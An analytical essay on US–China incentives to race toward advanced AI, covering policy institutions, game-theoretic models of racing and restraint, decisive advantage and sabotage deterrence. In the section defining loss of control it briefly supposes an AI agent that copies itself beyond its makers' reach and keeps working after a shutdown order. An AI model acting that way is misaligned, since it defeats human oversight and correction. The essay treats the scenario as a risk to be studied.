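# Chinese and Western incentives on advanced AI, and how a rival state would treat AGI risk

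## What is the dispute, and who decides AI policy in China and the West?

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government treats the other as its chief AI rival. American worry about losing an "AI race" dates from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles immediately took notice. Nine years later, people routinely cite the same worry in reply to proposals to develop AI more slowly.

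The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reduces that reply to four steps:

1. The United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. So the United States cannot slow down.

Politicians used the argument in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they shared his concern. President Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead and should stay there "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake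 America. Trump also dismissed the warnings, saying they were about things that would not happen. Someone who believes that already rejects the argument's premise, so we cannot infer from Trump's appeal to China what he would do if Chinese laboratories stopped.

The claim that America cannot slow down alone rests on what it would lose by holding back while a rival pressed on. Amodei accepts a weaker version of this claim. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that his essay tied America's room to slow down to the lead its companies hold over China, and asked for tighter controls on chip exports to protect that lead. On this view, a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to be more careful, and a larger lead lets it be more careful. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank,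 told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real, meaning that each side has reason to press on whatever the other does, though both would gain if both stopped. But Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival. If he is right, America would lose less by slowing down alone than the claim implies. Sheehan also argues, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), that each government can reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does.

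China's reaction to Amodei's essay in September is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the country will not slow down. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering", and the *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Some observers concluded that China had rejected cooperation on safety outright. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official replies were overwhelmingly about how Amodei wrote about China and barely mentioned slowing down. They also note that Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had raised the same idea in June and July without drawing any official Chinese statement. Amodei's essay was also more prominent, however, so its more hostile tone may not be the only reason it drew a response. Sheehan and Zhuang encountered scepticism about motives and feasibility in the wider Chinese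 technology and policy community, but also some interest in a slower pace among influential advisers.

Optimists have the same burden of proof. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, said mutual slowing "should be easy". Coxon supported this with a hope about Chinese developers but cited no Chinese commitment.

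### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A single system that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and plan its experiments as well as the staff do would qualify, but a program that can only read X-rays would not, even if it read them better than any doctor. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so a Chinese plan that uses it may refer to something much like an ordinary chatbot.

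Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. One proposed route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces stronger AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a chain of systems, each creating the next, and gives small early examples, such as using AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices. This loop might cause a very fast rise in ability, called an intelligence explosion, though Ord allows that the gains could also fizzle out. The possibility of an explosion matters to the dispute because a fast loop would widen the gap between a leader and a rival only a few months behind, which makes second place look more dangerous.

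Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the phrase for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". One example would be an AI agent that copied itself onto computers its makers could not reach and kept working after they ordered it to shut down. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It can arise without loss of control, since terrorists might use an obedient AI to design a pandemic. Losing control also does not always mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes among the permanent outcomes a world in which humanity survives but is completely marginalised.

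The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is particularly easy to misunderstand in translation because it covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) gives the example of China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. The regulators mainly wanted to stop politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights, but an English reader might take "safety evaluation" to mean a test for dangerous capabilities.

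### Who decides in China

The Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs together make up the party-state. Xi Jinping, the Politburo and its Standing Committee take the high-level decisions, as Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* explains. Central commissions, most of which Xi chairs without always managing their details, carry the decisions out alongside the Party Secretariat and the State Council. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, maps the bodies that handle AI:

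| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Party centre (Xi, the Politburo, central commissions) | Gives political direction and approval; holds the real power over state bodies |
| State Council | Issues the main development plans, including the 2017 plan and the 2025 AI+ programme for spreading AI through the economy |
| Cyberspace Administration | Writes and enforces binding rules on content and security; runs the registration and testing of models before release |
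| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy across ministries and leads work on AI+ |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes industrial uses; its subordinate bodies set standards, test and certify |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on science strategy and funds major projects |
| Ministry of State Security | Runs foreign intelligence; takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities |
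| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads AI diplomacy, with its arms control department coordinating |

Power has shifted among these bodies more than once. After 2017, the science ministry led AI policy and the Cyberspace Administration had only a marginal role, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration then became the main regulator because the first binding rules covered what algorithms show the public. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, China's leaders became alarmed by the gap with the United States and apparently asked the planning commission to coordinate policy. Nobody announced that role, and Sheehan cannot confirm how it works.

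The agencies also have different purposes. The Cyberspace Administration developed around protecting the Party's control of information, while the planning commission is responsible for growth. In 2023 the government moved some powers over data from the Cyberspace Administration to a new office under the planning commission. The office's job is to put data to productive use. A year later, when Chinese experts pressed for a national AI safety institute, parts of the bureaucracy reportedly competed to control it, and the government settled for an association of existing organisations. Sheehan treats any outside account of such struggles as partly informed speculation. That caution applies equally to confident claims that the Chinese state is secretly racing and to claims that it is secretly worried.

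### How much authority a Chinese text carries

Many bodies publish on AI, so the weight of a quotation depends on its source. Xi's speeches, decisions of the Party's Central Committee and official readouts of Politburo meetings carry the most authority. Some of those meetings are study sessions, at which an outside expert briefs the leaders. CSIS, another Washington think tank, says the choice of subject may show what the leaders consider important. State Council plans rank next, followed by rules from ministries and the Cyberspace Administration.

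The Party press, which includes *People's Daily* and the theory journal *Qiushi*, has less authority than these formal documents. CSIS describes *People's Daily* as the designated channel for the Party's official views. Standards bodies and expert committees rank below the press, and individual scholars have the least authority.

The *Global Times* is much less authoritative than *People's Daily*, though foreign reporters quote it often. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) criticizes journalists for amplifying the most available sources over the most authoritative. It cites a *Guardian* headline, based on a *Global Times* editorial, which said "state media" had urged China to plan to take Taiwan by force.

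Wording also helps to trace authority. RAND, an American research institute, describes the Party's fixed formulations, or *tifa*, which Party media repeat verbatim and which must be traceable to a leader or leading institution. Their weight comes from their place in Party documents, not from how often they are repeated.

Policy language in China can move from a single ministry to the top leadership, as a phrase about human control of AI did. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry published nonbinding ethical norms asking that AI stay "always under human control". In October 2023, Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative with nearly the same words. In July 2024, the Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage that also dealt with disasters and threats to public health. Sheehan takes the sequence as evidence of rising concern, but notes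 that the official commentary left unclear which dangers the leaders had in mind.

Statements from the highest authorities therefore do not always change what companies do. A remark by Xi may require nothing new of them, while a technical standard from a body under the Cyberspace Administration can determine which tests a model must pass before release.

Scholars also matter because they often supply the ideas that officials later adopt. A series of papers from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced the concepts in China's early AI rules back to academics, bureaucrats and journalists. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that such people generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. It adds that their warnings about AI are probably not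 a show for foreigners, since most of those it examined were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences.

By these standards, the replies to Amodei fall well short of a decision by the Party centre. The foreign ministry speaks officially, but its role in AI policy is diplomatic, and newspaper editorials carry even less weight. No comparable text says that China will slow down, either. A *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*. These texts don't support the flat claim that China will not slow down, or a claim that it will.

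### Who decides in the West

In the United States, private laboratories set the pace of AI development. In September David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, told them to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". That advice is hard to reconcile with the administration's position. If a company may responsibly slow down when it sees danger in its own models, the need to beat China cannot be an absolute bar to slowing down. But the companies cannot do everything they ask for on their own, because only a government can impose the export controls that Amodei wanted or hold a reluctant competitor to the same limits.

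Elected politicians disagree with one another too. Trump conceded that AI needs some regulation but did not specify any. Superville and Tang report that Johnson wanted company leaders in one room to work out safeguards, while Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for action to slow development. Neither offered concrete steps. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident.

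The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already covers loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code's definition, which is people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and founded a state institute to test advanced models. Neither the European Union nor Britain controls the American laboratories, so a European rule is poor evidence of what "the West" will do about the most advanced AI.

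Company executives dominate the American debate. In China, Sheehan observes, business leaders are less eager or able to shape policy in public, and senior academics fill the government's advisory bodies. Comparing Altman's statements with those of a Tsinghua University professor therefore means comparing people with different jobs and different freedom to speak.

Chinese commentators also overlook disagreements within America. Qi (2026) reported in the *Global Times* article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that Chinese experts think Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal of a moratorium share the underlying aim of containing China.

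## When would a state have reason to race despite the risk?

Whether slowing down alone would make sense for America depends on how much it values each possible outcome, how dangerous it thinks racing is, and what it expects China to do. A simple game with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Two states each choose to race towards the most powerful AI or to restrain themselves. W is the value to a state of leading alone, S of sharing the technology at a careful pace, L of losing to the rival, and X of a catastrophe that ruins both. Catastrophe has probability p1 if one state races and p2 if both do. If both race and survive, each is equally likely to win, so each expects the average of W and L.

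A state then has four possible payoffs:

- Both restrain: S
- It races and the rival restrains: (1 − p1)W + p1X
- It restrains and the rival races: (1 − p1)L + p1X
- Both race: (1 − p2)(W + L)/2 + p2X

Let W = 100, S = 70, L = 0 and X = −200, and suppose that racing is fairly safe, with p1 = 5% and p2 = 10%. Against a restrained rival, a state expects 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85 from racing and 70 from restraint. Against a racing rival, it expects 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25 from racing and −10 from restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does, but when both states race each gets 25 instead of the 70 it would get if both held back.

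If the danger triples, so that p1 = 15% and p2 = 30%, racing against a restrained rival yields only 55, while holding back yields 70. Against a racing rival, racing yields −25 and restraint −30, so racing is slightly better. Each state now does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Two states will hold back if they trust each other and race if they don't, even if neither wants to dominate the other.

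In the final case, the danger stays at the higher level but L rises to 20, which makes losing more bearable. If the rival races, restraint is now worth −13 and racing −18. A state should hold back even then, because the added danger of joining the race outweighs the chance of winning.

| Assumptions | Rival restrains: race / restrain | Rival races: race / restrain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 = 5%, p2 = 10%, L = 0 | 85 / 70 | 25 / −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
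| p1 = 15%, p2 = 30%, L = 0 | 55 / 70 | −25 / −30 | Stag hunt |
| p1 = 15%, p2 = 30%, L = 20 | 55 / 70 | −18 / −13 | Restraint is always better |

A state gains by racing against a restrained rival when (1 − p1)W + p1X > S. Rearranging gives W − p1(W − X) > S, so p1 must be below (W − S)/(W − X). With these numbers, the threshold is 30/300, or 10%, which is the boundary between the first two rows. If catastrophe were ten times worse, at −2,000, the threshold would fall to about 1.4%.

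L does not appear in this formula. The argument that America must race because defeat would be intolerable therefore gives it a reason to race if China is racing, but not if China would hold back.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result. It sets the value of a mutual pause at zero and calculates how likely doom must be before an agreement to pause becomes stable. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Some heads of AI companies have put the risk at 10% or more, so the post concludes that an agreement is feasible by their own estimates. However, they do not run the governments that would have to sign, and a stable agreement still requires each side to believe that the other is keeping it.

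Restraint is also safer in this game than it would be in reality, because two states that develop AI carefully might still lose control of it. If careful development carried a 5% risk of its own, the threshold for racing would rise from 10% to 14.5%, because restraint would reduce the risk by less. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports a stronger argument from some advocates of racing, that safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems, so a slower pace would also slow safety research. If that were entirely true, racing would add no danger and there would be no case for restraint.

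### Does a second racer make things worse?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a related model and reach a different answer. They assume that even if only one state accelerates, both bear the whole expected cost, c. The first state to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. A state that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of arriving first. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. For example, if A − B is 100 and x is 20%, accelerating is worth 30, so a shared cost above 30 makes mutual caution stable.

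Mutual acceleration is also stable in their model, however large c is. Once the rival has accelerated, holding back no longer prevents the harm, so a state may as well try to win. The table's last row differs because a second racer there doubles the risk. The case for holding back alone therefore depends on whether a second reckless project would add much to the danger from the first. If any misaligned superintelligence would be fatal, two projects give two chances of building one. The second project adds little danger if the first system to arrive determines the outcome and the extra competition doesn't make anyone hurry more.

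A state's reason to race also depends on how soon it expects AGI. Abraham and colleagues extend the game to many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the states earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. Suppose accelerating has a net advantage of 20 in the round when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 50% a round, ordinary returns must be at least 20 higher at the careful pace to keep a state from accelerating. If the chance is 10%, a difference of about 2.2 is enough. So a government that thinks AGI is distant has little reason to rush for it, even if it values the prize as highly as its rival does. This holds only if the careful pace earns higher ordinary returns, which may not be true for a company fighting for customers.

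### Which differences between China and the West would matter

The two governments could differ in their beliefs about risk. Suppose one thinks the probabilities are 5% and 10%, while the other thinks they are 15% and 30%. The confident government races whatever its rival does. The worried one would prefer mutual restraint, but it expects its rival to race, so it races too, for a payoff of −25 instead of the −30 it would get by holding back. One confident state is therefore enough to make both race. A foreign observer who saw this could easily conclude that neither government was worried, which is one reason beliefs are hard to infer from conduct.

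The more a state fears losing, the more confident it must be that its rival will show restraint before it does so itself. In the stag hunt with L = 0, a state should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 25%. If losing meant subjugation, at L = −100, it would need to be about 79% sure. The two governments might therefore agree completely about the danger of AI and still act differently because one fears defeat more. If losing is as bad as catastrophe, a state whose rival is racing does better to race too, unless racing is certain to end in catastrophe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote a warning of this kind from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, and compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Rendall et al. expect that some officials facing a choice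 to "risk omnicide or lose" would accept the risk.

The more a state values leading, the more risk it would accept to race. If W were 150 instead of 100, a state would race against a restrained rival at any risk below about 23%. If W were 80, barely above the value of sharing, it would do so only below 3.6%. A government that wants AI mainly for its factories and hospitals may be close to the lower threshold, since it can get most of what it wants without being first, while one that expects the leader to set the terms of world politics will be closer to the higher threshold.

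Suppose a state that is behind has a less than even chance of winning if both race. At the higher risks, it should join a race only if that chance is above 43%; at the lower risks, 11% is enough. A lagging state that takes the danger seriously therefore has more to gain from a mutual slowdown than the leader does. It also has more reason to distrust one, because a slowdown may keep it behind. If the leader stops alone, the lagging state has a chance to overtake it, which is what Speaker Johnson feared in September.

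All these payoffs are measured from the decision-maker's point of view. A ruler may value staying in power more than the nation's prospects, and a commenter on the LessWrong post points out that an ageing leader might hope superintelligence would extend his life. Such private gains raise W without making anyone else better off.

### How much care a lead can buy

The game so far treats racing as a yes-or-no choice, but developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a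 rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the outcome depends on the gap between the top two, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so its chance of winning without a disaster is at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up gives up once s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which happens when s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader with a gap of 0.3 sets its safety at only 30%, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

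This result supports Amodei's view that a larger lead leaves more room for care. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, similarly warned that near-equal capabilities would probably trigger a race to the bottom, and wanted America to extend its advantage as far as possible. But the formula includes enmity (e) as well as the lead (Δ), and halving enmity allows as much extra safety as doubling the lead. A policy that doubled both America's lead and the hostility would leave the leader no safer than before, provided it started below full enmity. Export controls could increase both, and we cannot tell from the model which effect would be larger.

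Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams at full enmity, with μ = 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if all capabilities are public. Teams cut corners when they know the contest is close, which they have no particular reason to do if they know nothing. With public information, halving enmity lowers the chance from 42% to 23%, while increasing the number of teams to five instead raises it to 67%.

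The teams in the model choose alone and cannot make agreements, so the finding that information about rivals' progress can increase danger does not mean the United States and China should hide their progress from each other. A treaty would need that information, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Even in the model, public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low.

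The model also assumes that every team knows how danger rises as safety falls. A leading team that doubts the danger has no reason to give up any of its lead for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes Washington would treat safety as an important goal when the time came.

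### Would the winner dominate?

Losing would be much worse if advanced AI gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that without such an advantage there is no race in the strict sense, just as there is no race for GDP. The country in second place could carry on and perhaps catch up.

Aschenbrenner made one of the best-known cases for decisive advantage. He compared the military value of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons, and expected those who had it to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". He reasoned that huge numbers of AI researchers would speed up weapons development so much that a modest lead in AI would become a very large lead in arms. The leading state might find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, and the rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer protect it.

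Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds a similar view. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and in September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In his interview with Thompson, Matt Sheehan took Bessent to mean that a China with superintelligence could destroy US cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep America permanently subservient. Sheehan added that people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to accept.

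The political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), is one of the sceptics. Rendall and colleagues summarize him as arguing that a nuclear state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Brilliant designs must also go through procurement and production before they become weapons. Other sceptics expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

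Rendall and colleagues are not fully persuaded. They argue that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable, and they compare people speculating about a superintelligence's abilities to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

The sceptics have the stronger case on nuclear weapons, because an attacker would have to get so much right. Nuclear deterrence does not require most of a country's missiles to survive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observe that America might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major city to do so. An attacker would therefore need near-certainty of destroying or intercepting every warhead, using systems it had never tried in war. The gorilla argument shows that we can't rule out an attacker achieving this, but not that a government should expect it.

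Losing could still do a country great harm even if deterrence held. RAND has a separate term, "decisive economic advantage", for the point at which an early lead in AGI becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. The losing country might keep its independence but lose much of its income and influence. In the game, that would put L well below S but far above subjugation.

Belief in a decisive advantage affects policy whether or not the belief is true. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to advise the American government after an AGI appeared. Those who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. The participants were not making real decisions, but the result fits the model, in which advisers who differ about L will differ about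 racing even if they agree about everything else.

A government can also make losing less terrible through its own efforts. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Although they do not present this as a plan for winning or slowing the race, defences that raised L from 0 to 20 would remove the reason to race at the higher risks in the table.

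### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that Aschenbrenner and Bessent are right about decisive advantage, but contend that this makes racing self-defeating. They also assume that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that the same assumptions that made racing attractive give rise to three dangers.

The first danger is war, because if superintelligence would let America disarm China, China has strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeds. America could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win the race itself. The first condition contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. And if China thinks it can win, America can't be confident of winning.

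Racing also makes loss of control more likely. An advantage is decisive only if capabilities jump too fast for rivals to respond, and such a jump is also the hardest to supervise. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever commanded the system would have unprecedented power at home, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy would survive.

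"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that states face a "trust dilemma", a form of stag hunt in which each prefers mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. A system for verifying restraint could then be enough to prevent a race. The paper considers such a system feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI.

The argument works well against anyone who cites decisive advantage as a reason to race but ignores how a rival would respond. It is weaker as a proof that states are in a stag hunt, because that depends on figures such as the probability of loss of control, on which Katzke and Futerman take no position. A government that put the combined risk of war and loss of control at 5%, and valued the outcomes as in the table, would still gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman's claim about verification also looks harder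 to defend now that companies use the same data centres for commercial services and for their most advanced research.

Their conclusion covers only a race for superintelligence. They note that America can try to stay ahead in technology generally without such a race, and that ordinary AI progress would spread gradually through the economy, giving rivals time to keep up.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

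A rival that fears losing could also sabotage the leader's project, an option the simple game leaves out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that this threat could deter states from bidding for AI dominance. Any state considering a bid would expect its rivals to respond with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

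The threat of sabotage would not have to be very reliable. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone yields 85 and restraint yields 70. If successful sabotage would leave the racer with nothing, about an 18% chance of success is enough to make racing a mistake. But the threat deters racing only if sabotage would leave the racer worse off than restraint. If sabotage only returned both states to sharing, the racer would still get 70 and would have lost nothing by trying.

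The rival must also be willing to act. Suppose it expects −10 if the leader's race goes ahead and 70 if sabotage stops it, and that a war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. It should then accept a risk of war of up to about 30%. This figure is so high almost entirely because the rival believes losing would be dreadful, so the same belief that drives a state to race would also drive its opponent to attack. With L at 60, the rival would accept a risk of less than 9%.

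Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would carry out such threats. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a major AI programme. Strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. AI progress is also much harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so a government might not know when its rival had crossed the line. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

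Katzke and Futerman take the possibility of an attack more seriously, because an attack need not be nuclear. A state might think it could keep a cyberattack or a conventional strike limited, and so be more tempted to launch one. It would also have to act before the rival's system was finished, while the evidence of danger was still incomplete. A threat that deters only when both sides can see the same warning signs is a poor substitute for an agreement, because it needs much of the same monitoring and adds the risk that one side misreads the signs and attacks.

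## Is building AGI a goal of the Chinese state, or of its companies?

Chinese policy documents give some evidence of how much Beijing values reaching AGI first and how soon it expects AGI, but foreign analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Some think Beijing wants AI mainly for its factories and hospitals and gives AGI little priority. Others think AGI has been part of the state's strategy since 2017. The aims of Chinese companies are easier to establish, because several founders have said they want to build AGI.

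### AGI in the main state texts

The research topics in the State Council's 2017 plan included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", as Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* points out. This was one item in a long list and had no target or date of its own. At a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018, Xi urged scientists to explore the field's uncharted frontiers and described AI as a way to win the initiative in global technological competition, but he did not use the term AGI.

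The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), is ambiguous because *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on China's latest five-year plan that the Chinese term describes how widely a system can be used, while American definitions usually compare the system with human intelligence. A chatbot that can translate, write code and answer legal questions might count as *tongyong* even if it did all three worse than a competent professional.

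The ambiguity became important in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong* AI. In early 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic about China's interest in AGI. The sceptic cites an article that *People's Daily* published a couple of months after the Politburo meeting, which contrasted *tongyong* AI with specialised AI and said *tongyong* AI was in its early stages. Since *People's Daily* is an official Party newspaper, this is fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that the leaders were thinking of systems like ChatGPT.

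Xi held another study session on AI in April 2025. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, reports that state television told officials in its headline to "maintain an application-oriented approach". Xi spoke of China's plentiful data, complete industrial system and vast market, and wanted AI to upgrade traditional industries. He also called for advances in basic theory and for AI hardware and software under China's own control, and told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and win the advantage in AI. Analysts who think Beijing is indifferent to AGI tend to quote the remarks about applications, while those who think AGI is central tend to quote the remarks about theory and advantage, though neither group quotes Xi using the term.

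Four months later, the State Council (2025) issued AI+, its programme for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants more than 70% of the country to be using "new generation" smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035, it wants China to have become an "intelligent" economy and society. The text never mentions AGI. The closest passage, on improving models, supports "multi-path technology exploration" and new model architectures. The State Council also asks for faster progress on very large computing clusters, which would be useful both for training AGI and for serving ordinary customers.

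The adoption targets do not require anything close to AGI. The State Council's examples of new-generation devices include AI-powered phones, smart home appliances and internet-connected cars. China could make much of the progress toward the targets as people replace their old phones.

AGI finally appears in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government published in March 2026 to set policy until 2030. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, translates the key phrase as a call to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Costigan translates the same Chinese words as "general-purpose AI". Qian accepts that this was a safe reading in 2017 but doubts that it still is. She points out that the plan deals with general-purpose large models separately, in the next sentence.

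Qian's translation is more convincing. General-purpose chatbots had been in wide use for more than three years by then, so the government had no need to explore how to build them. The drafters probably meant something nobody had built yet, though they did not say how capable it would have to be. They also listed a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among their frontier research projects, under brain science rather than AI.

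Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if the phrase in the 2017 plan meant something other than AGI, though the new wording is clearer. AGI is still a very small part of the plan. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous five-year plan. Almost all of the new attention went to computing power, data, chips and uses of AI. The plan gives AGI no deadline, budget or lead agency, and Qian notes that the executive summary omits it. Costigan adds that the government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention it either. She infers that officials see AGI as worthwhile for researchers to pursue but not urgent.

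### Why Beijing wants AI in the economy

AI+ responds to economic problems that China would have even without a rivalry with America. The *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* on the new five-year plan acknowledges considerable pressure on employment and incomes, and says demographic change is creating new problems for growth and for governing society. China has a low birth rate and expects its workforce to shrink. If fewer workers must support more pensioners, each worker has to produce more for living standards to keep rising. The State Council therefore wants AI agents in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill.

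The leadership also hopes to modernise manufacturing without giving up older industries. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, explains that officials see industrial AI as a way to raise total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For example, a steelworks that used AI to cut waste and predict breakdowns would produce more with the same staff and furnaces. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, connect this to a longer effort to move China away from growth based on cheap exports. China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan* reports that AI-related industries are expected to grow to more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.5 trillion) under the plan.

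Growth also matters politically, because the Party does not face competitive elections and relies heavily on rising living standards to justify holding power. AI that improved factories and clinics within a few years would help raise living standards, even if AGI never arrived.

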